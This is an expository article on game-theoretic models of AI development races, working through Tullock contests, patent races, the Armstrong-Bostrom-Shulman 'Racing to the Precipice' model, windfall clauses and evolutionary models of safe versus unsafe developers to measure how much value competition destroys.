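# Formal Models of AI Races and How Much Future Value Competition Destroys

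## How a race model measures lost value

Formal models of AI races describe mathematically how laboratories or states compete to be first to a powerful technology, with each adding to the danger by hurrying. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers build these models to measure how much worse off all the rivals end up when each acts sensibly in its own interest than if they had agreed on a pace. The models use game theory, the branch of mathematics about choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They take much of their structure from older economic research on firms that race for a patent, and add a disaster that can ruin the winner along with the losers.

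Estimates of how much value competition destroys vary widely between models. In some, rivals lose nearly all the value they could have had. In others, they slow down voluntarily or wait longer than they should. Comparing these results requires a single definition of lost value with a few parts.

### The parts of a race model

The players are the rivals, two in the simplest models and any number $N$ in others. Each player chooses a speed, a budget or a level of care. The prize is the difference between what a player gets if it finishes first and what it gets if another player does. If a market is worth 100 and the winner takes 70 while the loser gets 30, the prize is 40.

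The disaster is a harmful outcome that becomes more likely as rivals rush. In some models it harms only the rival that caused it, as a faulty product hurts the firm that sold it, and in others it harms everyone.

In continuous-time models, the risk of disaster is described by a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazard adds up over time, but the probability of disaster grows more slowly than the sum, because a disaster that ends the game can happen only once. If the accumulated hazard is $H$, the chance of avoiding disaster is $e^{-H}$. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which accumulates to 0.12 over a year and means a probability of disaster of about 11 percent.

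A hazard rate also acts like a discount rate. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) apply the usual discount for waiting to each moment's profit and also multiply it by the probability that the firms survive until then. A constant hazard of 2 percent a year therefore reduces the present value of a firm's future profits by exactly as much as adding two percentage points to the discount rate would.

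Solving the model means finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Such an equilibrium need not be good for anybody. Some games have several equilibria, and then the loss from racing has no single value. For intermediate levels of danger, for example, Fudenberg and Koh find one equilibrium in which both firms race and another in which they hold back.

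The coordinated benchmark is the best total payoff the rivals could reach if one rule set all their choices. A technology that arrives sooner is usually worth more, so even perfectly coordinated rivals may accept some haste and danger rather than stop. Some papers use a narrower benchmark for convenience. Gan, for instance, considers only rules that give every laboratory the same share of computing power for research. A rule that was allowed to treat laboratories differently could do as well or better, so a loss measured against the narrower benchmark is, if anything, too small.

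### The share of value lost

Write $W$ for the sum of the players' expected payoffs (whether to count everybody else's welfare as well is a separate choice). The share of value lost is

$$L = 1 - \frac{W(\text{race})}{W(\text{coordinated})}.$$

If racing costs the players nothing, $L$ is zero. If racing leaves them with nothing, $L$ is one.

The loss has two sources. Haste can raise the chance of disaster, and competing can burn resources or time that the players would rather have kept. In many models the total payoff is a product $W = S \cdot v$, where $S$ is the chance of avoiding disaster and $v$ is what the players have, net of costs and delay, if they avoid it. Then

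$$1 - L = \frac{S(\text{race})}{S(\text{coordinated})} \cdot \frac{v(\text{race})}{v(\text{coordinated})}.$$

Suppose racing halves the chance of survival and also uses up a fifth of what survivors would have had. The players keep $0.5 \times 0.8$, or 40 percent, so $L$ is 60 percent. Adding the two losses would give 70 percent, which overstates the damage because it counts some resources twice, once as used up by racing and once as destroyed by disaster.

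The second ratio can exceed one. In Gan's numerical example, three racing laboratories get through the dangerous period in 18 months, while coordinated ones take 69. He discounts the future at 0.25 percent a month, so arriving 51 months earlier makes whatever survives worth about 14 percent more. The racers' entire loss in this example therefore comes from the higher risk.

### A contest with no disaster

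The simplest case of pure waste is the Tullock contest, which economists name after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. $N$ equal players compete for a prize $V$. Each spends some amount $x_i$ that it cannot get back, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending $X$, as in a lottery where money buys tickets. Player $i$ expects

$$V\,\frac{x_i}{X} - x_i.$$

One more unit of spending raises the player's chance of winning by $(X - x_i)/X^2$ and costs one unit. The player stops where $V(X - x_i)/X^2 = 1$. Since the players are equal, put $X = Nx$ and solve:

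$$x = V\,\frac{N-1}{N^2}, \qquad X = V\,\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With two players and a prize of 100, each spends 25, and neither can gain by spending more or less. Against a rival who spends 25, a player expects to net 18.6 by spending 10, 25 by spending 25, and 21.5 by spending 40.

If the two players had agreed to spend nothing and draw lots, they would have shared the full 100. The benchmark is $V$ and a race among $N$ players leaves $V/N$, so the fraction lost is $L = (N-1)/N$. Two players waste half the prize, and ten waste 90 percent. Economists call such a prize a *rent* and call its loss to competing effort *rent dissipation*. The model includes no disaster. The value is lost because the players spend to cancel out each other's efforts, which produces nothing useful.

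Even in this bare setting the loss depends on a number that the story leaves open, the contest's decisiveness: how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. The standard way to vary it is to raise each player's spending to a power $\tau$ before computing the shares. A result in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives each player's equilibrium payoff as

$$V\left(\frac{1}{N} - \tau\,\frac{N-1}{N^2}\right)$$

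so long as $\tau$ is below $N/(N-1)$, and zero from there on. Multiplying by $N$ and comparing with $V$ gives $L = \tau(N-1)/N$, up to a ceiling of one. Two players lose a quarter of the prize when $\tau$ is one half, and all of it when $\tau$ is 2. Ten players already lose everything at a $\tau$ of about 1.1.

The share of value lost also depends on the size of the prize relative to the whole market. In the earlier example of a market worth 100, the loser keeps 30 and the winner gets 70, so two players in the ordinary lottery contest compete for the difference of 40. They spend 20 between them and so lose 20 percent of the total value, compared with 50 percent when the winner takes everything.

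### Two laboratories and a shared disaster

In the next example, which uses invented numbers, the loss comes entirely from the risk of disaster. Two laboratories race for a prize of 100, and each can be cautious or hurry. Each laboratory that hurries adds 30 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If there is no disaster, each laboratory has a 50% chance of winning when both choose the same speed, and a laboratory that hurries alone has a 90% chance.

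If both laboratories are cautious, each gets 50. If only one hurries, the prize has a 70 percent chance of surviving, and its expected value of 70 is split into 63 for the laboratory that hurries and 7 for its rival. If both hurry, the chance of survival is 40 percent, and each laboratory expects 20. Each cell of the table lists laboratory A's payoff first.

| | B is cautious | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
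| **A is cautious** | 50, 50 | 7, 63 |
| **A hurries** | 63, 7 | 20, 20 |

If B is cautious, hurrying gives A 63 and caution gives A 50. If B hurries, hurrying gives A 20 and caution gives A 7. Hurrying is better for A either way, so it is A's dominant strategy, and the same holds for B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to hurry. Together they then expect 40, against 100 under joint caution, so $L$ is 60 percent. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected.

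When A alone abandons caution, the added danger lowers A's expected value by 15, which is 30 percent of the original 50, and lowers B's by another 15. A ignores B's loss, which is the hazard externality, the part of the risk created by one rival's speed that falls on others. A's better odds of winning also shift 28 from B to A, a transfer that comes from the contest and leaves their combined value unchanged. On balance, A gains 13 and B loses 43, so together they lose 30. Without the 28, self-protection alone would have kept A cautious.

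A common claim about AI races is that competition destroys most of the value at stake, meaning that $L$ is above one half. A model's structure alone rarely determines whether this is true. If each hurrier adds danger $d$ and the rest of the example stays the same, two hurriers survive with probability $1 - 2d$, so $L$ equals $2d$ when both hurry. Hurrying beats caution against a cautious rival when $90(1-d)$ is more than 50, which means $d$ is below about 44 percentage points. The condition is the same against a hurrying rival.

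So the game is a prisoner's dilemma for every positive $d$ below 44 points, and over that range the loss rises with $d$ from near zero to nearly 89 percent. The laboratories lose 10 percent of the value at 5 points, half at 25 points, and 80 percent at 40 points. At 45 points, a laboratory that hurried alone would expect 49.5, less than the 50 it would expect if it stayed cautious, so both stay cautious and the loss is zero. The race therefore destroys most of the value only when $d$ is between 25 and 44 points.

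The lost value also depends on how much a disaster harms the players. The example set their payoff after a disaster at zero, as if they merely failed to win. Suppose instead that the danger is back at 30 points and a disaster leaves each laboratory 40 worse off than if it had never started. Hurrying is still dominant, but only just. It yields 51 against 50 when the rival is cautious, and minus 4 against minus 5 when the rival hurries. The pair now expect minus 8 in total, and $L$ is 108 percent. A share above 100 percent means that the racers would have done better never to have had the technology. If a disaster leaves each laboratory 44 or more worse off, the race stops.

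### What a shared disaster adds to patent races

Economists had worked through much of this before anyone applied it to AI, using models in which the prize was a patent and there was no disaster. In *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979), each of several identical firms makes a one-off investment that determines its hazard rate of discovery. The mathematics is the same as for the hazard rate of disaster. The first firm to discover takes the whole prize. A firm's chance of being first is its own hazard rate divided by the sum of all the firms' hazard rates, so the race contains a Tullock-like contest.

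Unlike in the pure lottery, spending in this model does some good because it brings the invention forward. Coordinated firms would spend too, so only the excess is waste. Suppose there are two firms, a prize of 100, a discount rate of 5 percent a year, and an annual hazard rate that rises by 5 percentage points for each unit spent. (This simplifies Loury's model, which assumes that returns to spending eventually diminish.) Coordinated firms would spend 9 in total, expect a discounted prize of 90, and keep 81. Racing firms spend 25 each. The invention comes sooner, which raises the expected discounted prize to 98, but together they keep only 48. $L$ is about 41 percent, somewhat less than the half they would lose in the lottery.

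Loury identified two inefficiencies. First, with the number of firms fixed, each firm invests more than is best for the group because it ignores how its own speed reduces the others' chances. Second, too many firms enter. Where research has increasing returns at small scale, firms keep entering until expected profits are zero, at which point they have lost everything by the measure used here. Customers still get the invention early. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded more cautiously that, for society as a whole, competition in research speeds up innovation, "possibly beyond the socially optimal level".

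Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that neither model is quite a race. In Loury's setting, a firm's past research has no effect on its chance of success today, so no firm can pull ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues let experience accumulate, and studied a patent that would repay one firm's research but not that of two firms that both continued to the end. If the firm that is behind has no way to jump ahead, even the smallest head start determines immediately which firm stays in. The leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in pays even against an active rival. The follower can foresee that it would have to quit then, so it quits now. Only one firm does the research, so little or no spending is wasted.

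Competition becomes intense again when the follower can leapfrog the leader, either because a project has several stages and a laggard may finish the first one early, or because firms observe each other's progress only after a delay. Firms that are nearly level then compete hard until one gets far enough ahead that the other gives up. Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985) that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they added technological uncertainty and found that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes. Most of the waste in patent races therefore occurs when the race is close.

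Fudenberg and Koh distinguish their AI model from these predecessors by the shared risk of disaster that research creates. A firm that falls behind in a patent race can quit and keep the rest of its money, but under a shared risk it can quit and still lose everything because the leader hurried. Quitting early, which kept losses small in some patent races, therefore no longer guarantees a small loss. But the shared risk also gives each firm a selfish reason to go slowly, which a patent race does not. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing, much as the two laboratories above stopped hurrying once the danger that each of them added passed 44 points.

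## The first AI race model: teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race in which teams get ahead by skipping safety precautions, whereas firms in a patent race get ahead by spending money. It also adds a disaster that ruins everyone if the winner has skipped too many precautions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits this model with first formalizing the race to the bottom in AI development, and several later models extend it.

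### Capability, safety and enmity

Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, which is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. Each team then chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds the AI first. Its AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team that drops all its precautions gains exactly one point of score, so $\mu$ measures how widely capability varies relative to that maximum gain. If $\mu$ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can overtake a fully safe team of the highest capability by giving up a little over half of its own precautions. If $\mu$ is 4, dropping all precautions makes up only a quarter of the capability range.

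A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and $1 - e$ if a rival wins safely, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at $e = 1$ a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory. If the winner's AI is safe, a team gets $e$ more by winning than by losing.

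### Three states of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game three times, varying what the teams know when they choose.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. This sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the real position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route led there. Since all teams are in the same position, they choose the same $s$ and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team shaves its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of a rival is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting where the gain equals the cost:

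$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{disaster risk} = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en},$$

as long as $\mu$ is below $en$. From there on every team chooses full safety and the risk is zero.

Now let each team know its own capability $x$ but nobody else's. More capable teams still finish ahead, so a team wins if all $n-1$ rivals have drawn less than $x$, which has probability $(x/\mu)^{n-1}$. When the team shaves its safety by $\varepsilon$, it overtakes rivals that were slightly more capable. How many it overtakes depends on how closely scores bunch together, and scores rise with capability at the rate $1 - s'(x)$. Setting gain equal to cost gives

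$$se\,\frac{(n-1)x^{n-2}}{(1-s'(x))\,\mu^{n-1}} = \left(\frac{x}{\mu}\right)^{n-1}, \quad \text{or} \quad se(n-1) = x\,(1 - s'(x)).$$

A straight line solves this equation. Write $K = 1 + e(n-1)$. Then $s(x) = x/K$, up to a ceiling of 1. Weak teams gamble because they would probably lose anyway and so have little to protect. Averaging over the winner's capability gives

$$\text{disaster risk} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{n\mu}{(n+1)K} & \mu < K \\[2ex] \dfrac{K^n}{(n+1)\mu^n} & \mu \ge K. \end{cases}$$

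If everyone knows every capability, only the top two teams matter. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between them and let the leader choose safety $s$. The second team can let the leader win and expect $(1-e)s$, or it can undercut the leader by dropping its own safety just below $s - \Delta$, and expect about that much. Undercutting doesn't pay if $s - \Delta \le (1-e)s$, which means $s \le \Delta/e$. The leader therefore chooses $\Delta/e$, or full safety if the gap is at least $e$. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, obtain the same result as a limiting case of a more general model, and add that the second team chooses $(1-e)$ times the leader's safety. When the gap is below $e$, this keeps the second team's score level with the leader's, so the leader can't relax. Averaging over the possible gaps gives

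$$\text{disaster risk} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} & \mu < e \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} + \dfrac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^n} & \mu \ge e. \end{cases}$$

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following disaster risks, in percent.

| Enmity | $\mu$ | Teams | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 75 | 83 | 83 |
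| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 90 | 92 | 92 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 23 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 33 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50 | 78 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 80 | 86 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Less enmity makes the race safer in nearly every comparison and never makes it more dangerous. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except in the last two rows, where each team knows only its own capability. There, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five. In the other cases, Armstrong and colleagues favour encouraging teams to merge. According to Gan's summary, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) likewise find that fragmentation shifts an industry's resources toward speed.

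### When the race loses more than half

In all three cases the most capable team wins, just as it would if no team had cut precautions. The teams give up safety to get ahead of one another, but their ranking doesn't change. This competition is wasteful, as in the Tullock contest, but here it also creates a risk of disaster.

If the AI is safe, the teams' payoffs add up to $1 + (n-1)(1-e)$, whichever team wins. If all teams chose $s = 1$, they would get this total for certain. In the race, they get it only if the winner's AI is safe. The total cancels out, so the share of value lost, $L$, equals the equilibrium disaster risk. The teams could all choose full safety, which would remove the whole risk and leave no team worse off. But when $L$ is positive, full safety isn't an equilibrium, because some team would gain by cutting its precautions if the others kept theirs.

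So the race destroys most of the value when the disaster risk is above one half, which happens when $\mu$ is below a threshold that depends on what the teams know. The threshold is $en/2$ if they know nothing about capabilities, $(n+1)K/2n$ if each team knows only its own, and about $1.58e$ for two teams or $3.44e$ for five if they know everyone's. At the greatest enmity, $e = 1$, the three thresholds are 1, 1.5 and 1.58 for two teams, and 2.5, 3 and 3.44 for five.

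Two bitter rivals lose most of the value only if abandoning all precautions would close at least about 60 percent of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If they know nothing about either team's capability, it would have to close the whole gap. For five teams, 30 to 40 percent is enough. Armstrong and colleagues don't estimate $\mu$ for real AI development. They think it depends largely on the technology, and suggest steering research toward approaches in which risk-taking gains little.

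### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The result that drew the most attention is that information can raise the risk. The risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capabilities than in the other two cases. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a $\mu$ of 4, the risk is zero if the teams know nothing, 8 percent if each knows only its own capability, and 23 percent if each also knows its rival's.

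A team that doesn't know where it stands has an even chance of being ahead, so cutting corners on safety could ruin a race it may already be winning. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose. When two teams learn that they are nearly level, each knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. This last danger matters most at high $\mu$. If teams know only their own capabilities, the winner is reckless only when every team is weak, and the probability of that falls as $1/\mu^n$ for $n$ teams. If they know every team's capability, a close second team is enough to make the winner reckless, and the probability of that falls only as $1/\mu$. At a $\mu$ of 10, two teams with enmity 1 face a risk of 1.3 percent if each knows only its own capability and 9.7 percent if each knows both.

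When capability matters little and enmity is low, though, letting teams see each other's capabilities can make the race safer than letting each see only its own. Armstrong and colleagues include this exception in the body of the 2013 report but leave it out of the abstract, where they write as if anything a team learned about its own or its rivals' capabilities made the race more dangerous. By their formulas, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge for any number of teams whenever $e$ is below 1 and $\mu$ is no larger than $e$. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it remains safer until $\mu$ reaches 1.67, and with an enmity of 0.1 until about 4.1. Even at the greatest enmity, the two cases are equally dangerous for every $\mu$ up to 1.

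So secrecy between rivals helps only in part of the model's range, and Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that this part shrinks if luck helps determine who wins. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are more cautious in the abstract of the journal version (2016), where they make the practical lessons depend on whether the results "persist in more realistic models and analysis".

### How much rests on the assumptions

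The near-certain disaster at low $\mu$ in the 2013 model depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Under this rule, two teams that know they are exactly equal take no precautions, even at an enmity of 0.01, because the smallest cut in safety turns an even chance into certain victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let the probability of winning rise smoothly with a team's lead, at a rate set by a decisiveness parameter $m$. Two equal teams then choose a safety level of $2/(me)$, or full safety if that is above 1. At an enmity $e$ of 1, they take no risk while $m$ is 2 or less, but the risk of disaster reaches 50 percent when $m$ is 4 and 80 percent when $m$ is 10. At an enmity of 0.01, they take no risk until $m$ passes 200.

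In the model, only the winning team runs its AI, so the losers' carelessness harms nobody. Roussel and colleagues make a similar assumption and list it among their limitations, since a state that loses the race might still develop its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, for instance because both sides run dangerous tests along the way. This makes the race more dangerous, because a team's precautions now partly protect a rival's victory, which a hostile team doesn't value. If the loser's safety counts for as much as the winner's, two ignorant teams with an enmity of 1 and a $\mu$ of 0.5 face a disaster risk of 87.5 percent instead of 75 percent.

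Each team also chooses its safety only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe the equilibrium as the result of each team repeatedly cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts. But teams that can respond to cuts can also respond to restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms reset their speed at every date, and holding back is favoured by both patience and faster safety progress, which a one-move game can't include. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game it could make sense to pause until further safety gains become smaller than the gains from pre-empting the opponent.

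Safety's only drawback in the model is that it slows a team down, and enough of it removes all risk. If even the best precautions left a 20 percent chance of disaster, every payoff would shrink by a fifth, so the teams would behave as before and $L$ would stay the same. But $L$ would no longer equal the disaster risk. Two ignorant teams that used to face a 75 percent risk would now face 80 percent, and would still lose 75 percent of what they could have had.

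The model also gives no value to getting the AI sooner. If earlier arrival were worth something, coordinated teams would accept some risk to get it, and less of the danger would count as loss. The model understates the loss, however, by omitting the damage that haste does outside the racing team. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that rapid development also makes it harder for society to adapt, which a single safety number for each team can't capture.

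As far as the teams' choices go, a worse disaster is equivalent to a milder rivalry, so setting the value of disaster to zero is a less serious simplification than it looks. Suppose a disaster leaves every team at $-D$. Adding $D$ to all payoffs and dividing by $1 + D$ changes no decision, and gives the original game with an enmity of $e/(1+D)$. For two ignorant teams with an enmity of 1 and a $\mu$ of 0.5, the risk falls from 75 percent at $D = 0$ to 50 percent at $D = 1$, and reaches zero at $D = 3$. This also narrows the difference from the model of Roussel and colleagues, which they present as a departure because it lets the loss from a catastrophe exceed the value of victory.

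The worse disaster at $D = 1$ makes the race less likely to end badly, but it doubles the average loss. The two teams together have an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 2, so they expect to lose 0.5, and $L$ is 150 percent.

The disaster risk also depends on who bears the harm. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a later model in which causing a catastrophe hurts the culprit's own business, though the harm still reaches everyone. In the same two-team example from the 2013 model, adding a harm of half the prize lowers the disaster risk from 75 to 62.5 percent if it falls on both teams, and to 42 percent if it falls only on the team that caused the disaster. The risk is lower in the second case because winning recklessly is then worse than losing to an equally reckless rival.

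### Promising to share the winnings

If enmity drives the danger, anything that makes losing less painful should make the race safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) test this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by modeling a 2020 proposal from O'Keefe and colleagues that AI firms commit in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. In the model, the winner gives away a share $\tau$ of the prize, and a donation enmity $d$ measures how much the firms dislike seeing the money go to those causes. Like enmity, $d$ runs from 0, where a donation is as good as keeping the profit, to 1, where it is as bad as disaster.

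A safe winner now gets $1 - \tau d$, and a loser gets $(1-\tau)(1-e) + \tau(1-d)$. Dividing both by $1 - \tau d$ gives back the original game, with enmity multiplied by

$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}.$$

If $d$ is below 1, this factor is below 1 for any pledge. The winner and loser share in the donated part, so they compete only for the rest.

The main worked case has two firms that know each other's capabilities, with a $\mu$ of 2 and an enmity of 0.5. Without a clause, the disaster risk is 23 percent and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. If the donation enmity is 0.2, pledging half the prize lowers the risk to 13 percent and raises each firm's expected payoff to 0.67. Pledging all of it removes the risk and raises the payoff to 0.80. That is more than the 0.75 each firm would expect from full safety without a clause, because a donation is worth 0.8 to each firm, or 1.6 in total, while a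 profit is worth 1 to one firm and 0.5 to the other, or 1.5 in total.

Firms gain from a full pledge as long as the donation enmity is below one minus their expected payoff in the race without a pledge. That limit is about 0.42 here, and firms gain very little near it. At a donation enmity of 0.4, a full pledge removes the 23 percent risk of disaster but raises each firm's expected payoff only from 0.58 to 0.60, so nearly all the benefit goes to people outside the race.

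More dangerous races make firms more willing to sign. With five firms instead of two, the limit rises to 0.67, which is above their enmity of 0.5, so they would sign even if they liked the chosen causes less than a rival's victory. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making the race more dangerous to get signatures, since the negotiations might fail.

To stop firms from waiting for others to sign, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor joins. They also consider firms that negotiate late, when all capabilities are known. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety of $s$, the smallest pledge that brings it to full safety is $(1-s)/(1-ds)$, and the leader gains from it whenever $d$ is at most $1/(1+s)$. For example, if $d$ is 0.4, a leader that would have chosen a safety of 0.5 reaches full safety by pledging 62.5 percent of the prize, and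 its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Bova and colleagues conclude from results like these that firms which sign early would have no incentive to leave once they learned where they stood. But their own formulas show that a leader whose gap is at least $e$ chooses full safety even without the clause, so the clause costs it money and brings it no benefit. In the main worked case, the leader is that far ahead 56 percent of the time. The promise is then least reliable from the firm most likely to have to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a windfall may also gain the power to disrupt any legal proceedings to enforce the clause.

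## Repeated races between safe and unsafe developers, in theory and in experiments

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead divides the race into many rounds and lets developers copy whichever behaviour earns more. A developer that cuts corners on safety may lose everything in a disaster, but its rival carries on. Because each developer bears all the risk it creates, there is no hazard externality, and any value that racing destroys must come from the contest for the prize.

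### Rounds, speed and imitation

Two developers race to a finish line $T$ steps away. In each round, each developer plays either Safe, which costs $c$ and advances it one step, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and advances it $k > 1$ steps. A developer that always plays Unsafe therefore finishes in $T/k$ rounds. Each round, the two split a market worth $b$ in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish also wins a much larger prize $B$, which they split if they finish together.

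A developer that always plays Unsafe loses everything with probability $p$, and one that plays Unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Unsafe play may also be discovered in any round. A developer that is caught loses that round's income but not the prize, so discovery matters little when most of the payoff comes from the prize.

Han and colleagues compare three strategies. Some developers always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and conditionally safe developers start with Safe and then copy their rival's previous move, which game theorists call tit for tat.

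Han and colleagues study a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and copy successful strategies rather than work out an equilibrium. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff with another's, and the more the other earns, the more likely the first is to switch to the other's strategy. Very occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. In a large population, the strategy more likely to take over is the one that earns more when half the developers use each, which is called the *risk-dominant* strategy. It can spread even if everybody would have earned more without it.

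### When the finish line is near

If the race is short, the prize is much larger than the income from each round, so two safe developers each earn about $B/2T$ per round. The payoffs below are in units of that amount.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | $2k(1-p)$ | $k(1-p)$ |

Conditionally safe developers do no better than those that are always safe, because falling behind in the first round already costs them the prize.

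Two unsafe developers do worse than two safe ones when $k(1-p)$ is less than 1. Unsafe play spreads when it earns more against an even mix of rivals, which means that $3k(1-p)$ is more than 1. It therefore spreads and does harm when

$$1 - \frac{1}{k} < p < 1 - \frac{1}{3k}.$$

Below this range, unsafe play spreads and is beneficial, and above it, safe play takes over. If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones, the range runs from a risk of 33 percent to one of 78 percent.

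Inside the harmful range, the share of value lost is $L = 1 - k(1-p)$, which rises from zero at the lower boundary to two thirds at the upper one for any $k$. It passes one half at $p = 1 - 1/(2k)$, or 67 percent in the example. Above that risk, a developer with a safe rival does better by staying safe, so joint safety is also a Nash equilibrium wherever two developers lose most of the value. Unsafe play still spreads there because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets almost nothing.

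More rivals make this worse. With $N$ teams, Han and colleagues find that the upper boundary rises to

$$1 - \frac{1}{kN\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)},$$

because a single unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. For five teams and a $k$ of 1.5, unsafe play spreads up to a risk of 94 percent, where it destroys 91 percent of the value. Joint safety becomes an equilibrium only at a risk of 87 percent, by which point the loss is already 80 percent.

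The range in which unsafe play is beneficial depends on Han and colleagues' choice to measure payoffs per round, which makes the prize worth 50 percent more to a developer that finishes in two thirds of the time. This is reasonable if the winner can go straight on to another race, or if the technology is worth proportionally more when it comes sooner. If only total payoffs mattered, two unsafe developers would expect $(1-p)B$ between them and two safe ones would expect $B$. Unsafe play would then never be beneficial in a short race, and $L$ would equal $p$ at every level of risk where unsafe play spread, which would be up to 67 percent.

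### When the finish line is far away

In a very long race, the prize adds almost nothing to each round's payoff, so developers care about the income they earn along the way. Han and colleagues mostly use a market worth 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and a $k$ of 1.5. If no one ever detects unsafe play, two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn $2(1-p)$ each. When a safe developer races an unsafe one, the safe developer earns 0.6 per round and the unsafe one earns $2.4(1-p)$.

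Developers now do better if all are unsafe than if all are safe, until the risk reaches 50 percent. Against developers that are always safe, unsafe play spreads at risks up to 64 percent, so it does harm when the risk is between 50 and 64 percent. The loss in that range is at most 27 percent, far below the two thirds possible in a short race.

Conditionally safe developers change the result, because one that meets an unsafe rival loses ground for only one round and then earns as much as the rival. Han and colleagues calculate that conditional safety has the advantage over unsafe play once the risk exceeds 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, developers can therefore be too cautious. Just above 25 percent, two unsafe developers would earn almost 1.5 each instead of 1, so caution loses up to a third of the value. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should sometimes encourage risk-taking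 in a long race, for instance by monitoring developers less closely. If unsafe play has a 50 percent chance of being detected in each round, safe play spreads at every level of risk, even though two unsafe developers would still earn more at risks up to 33 percent.

Part of this excess caution arises because the payoff formula exempts a conditionally safe developer from the disaster when it meets an unsafe rival, even though it then plays Unsafe in every round after the first. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the threshold would move from 25 percent to 50 percent, exactly where joint unsafe play stops being beneficial. The case for encouraging risk-taking would then depend on the caution that monitoring causes.

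### Unequal positions in a network

Every pair of developers in this population is equally likely to meet, but in practice some companies compete in many markets and others in only one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places about a thousand developers on a network, where each races only against its neighbours and copies only them. The model leaves out the conditional strategy, so every developer is either always safe or always unsafe.

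Arranging developers on a regular grid, where each has four or eight neighbours, changes almost nothing. A scale-free network, in which most developers have a few links and a handful of hubs have very many, has a large effect that depends on the length of the race. In a short race, safe play survives over a much wider range of risks, although some unsafe play remains where it is harmful. In a long race, unsafe play becomes more common where it is beneficial, but also spreads somewhat into the range where it does harm.

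Hubs have this influence because Cimpeanu and colleagues add up each developer's payoffs from all its races. A hub takes part in more races, so it earns more in total and attracts imitators. This probably favours safety because of the payoffs in the short race. An unsafe hub does well while its neighbours are safe, but once they copy it, each of its races yields less than joint safety would, whereas a safe hub gains when its neighbours copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the hubs lose their advantage and the results are nearly the same as in the original model. The benefit of an unequal network therefore depends on whether developers imitate those who earn the most in total or those who earn the most per race.

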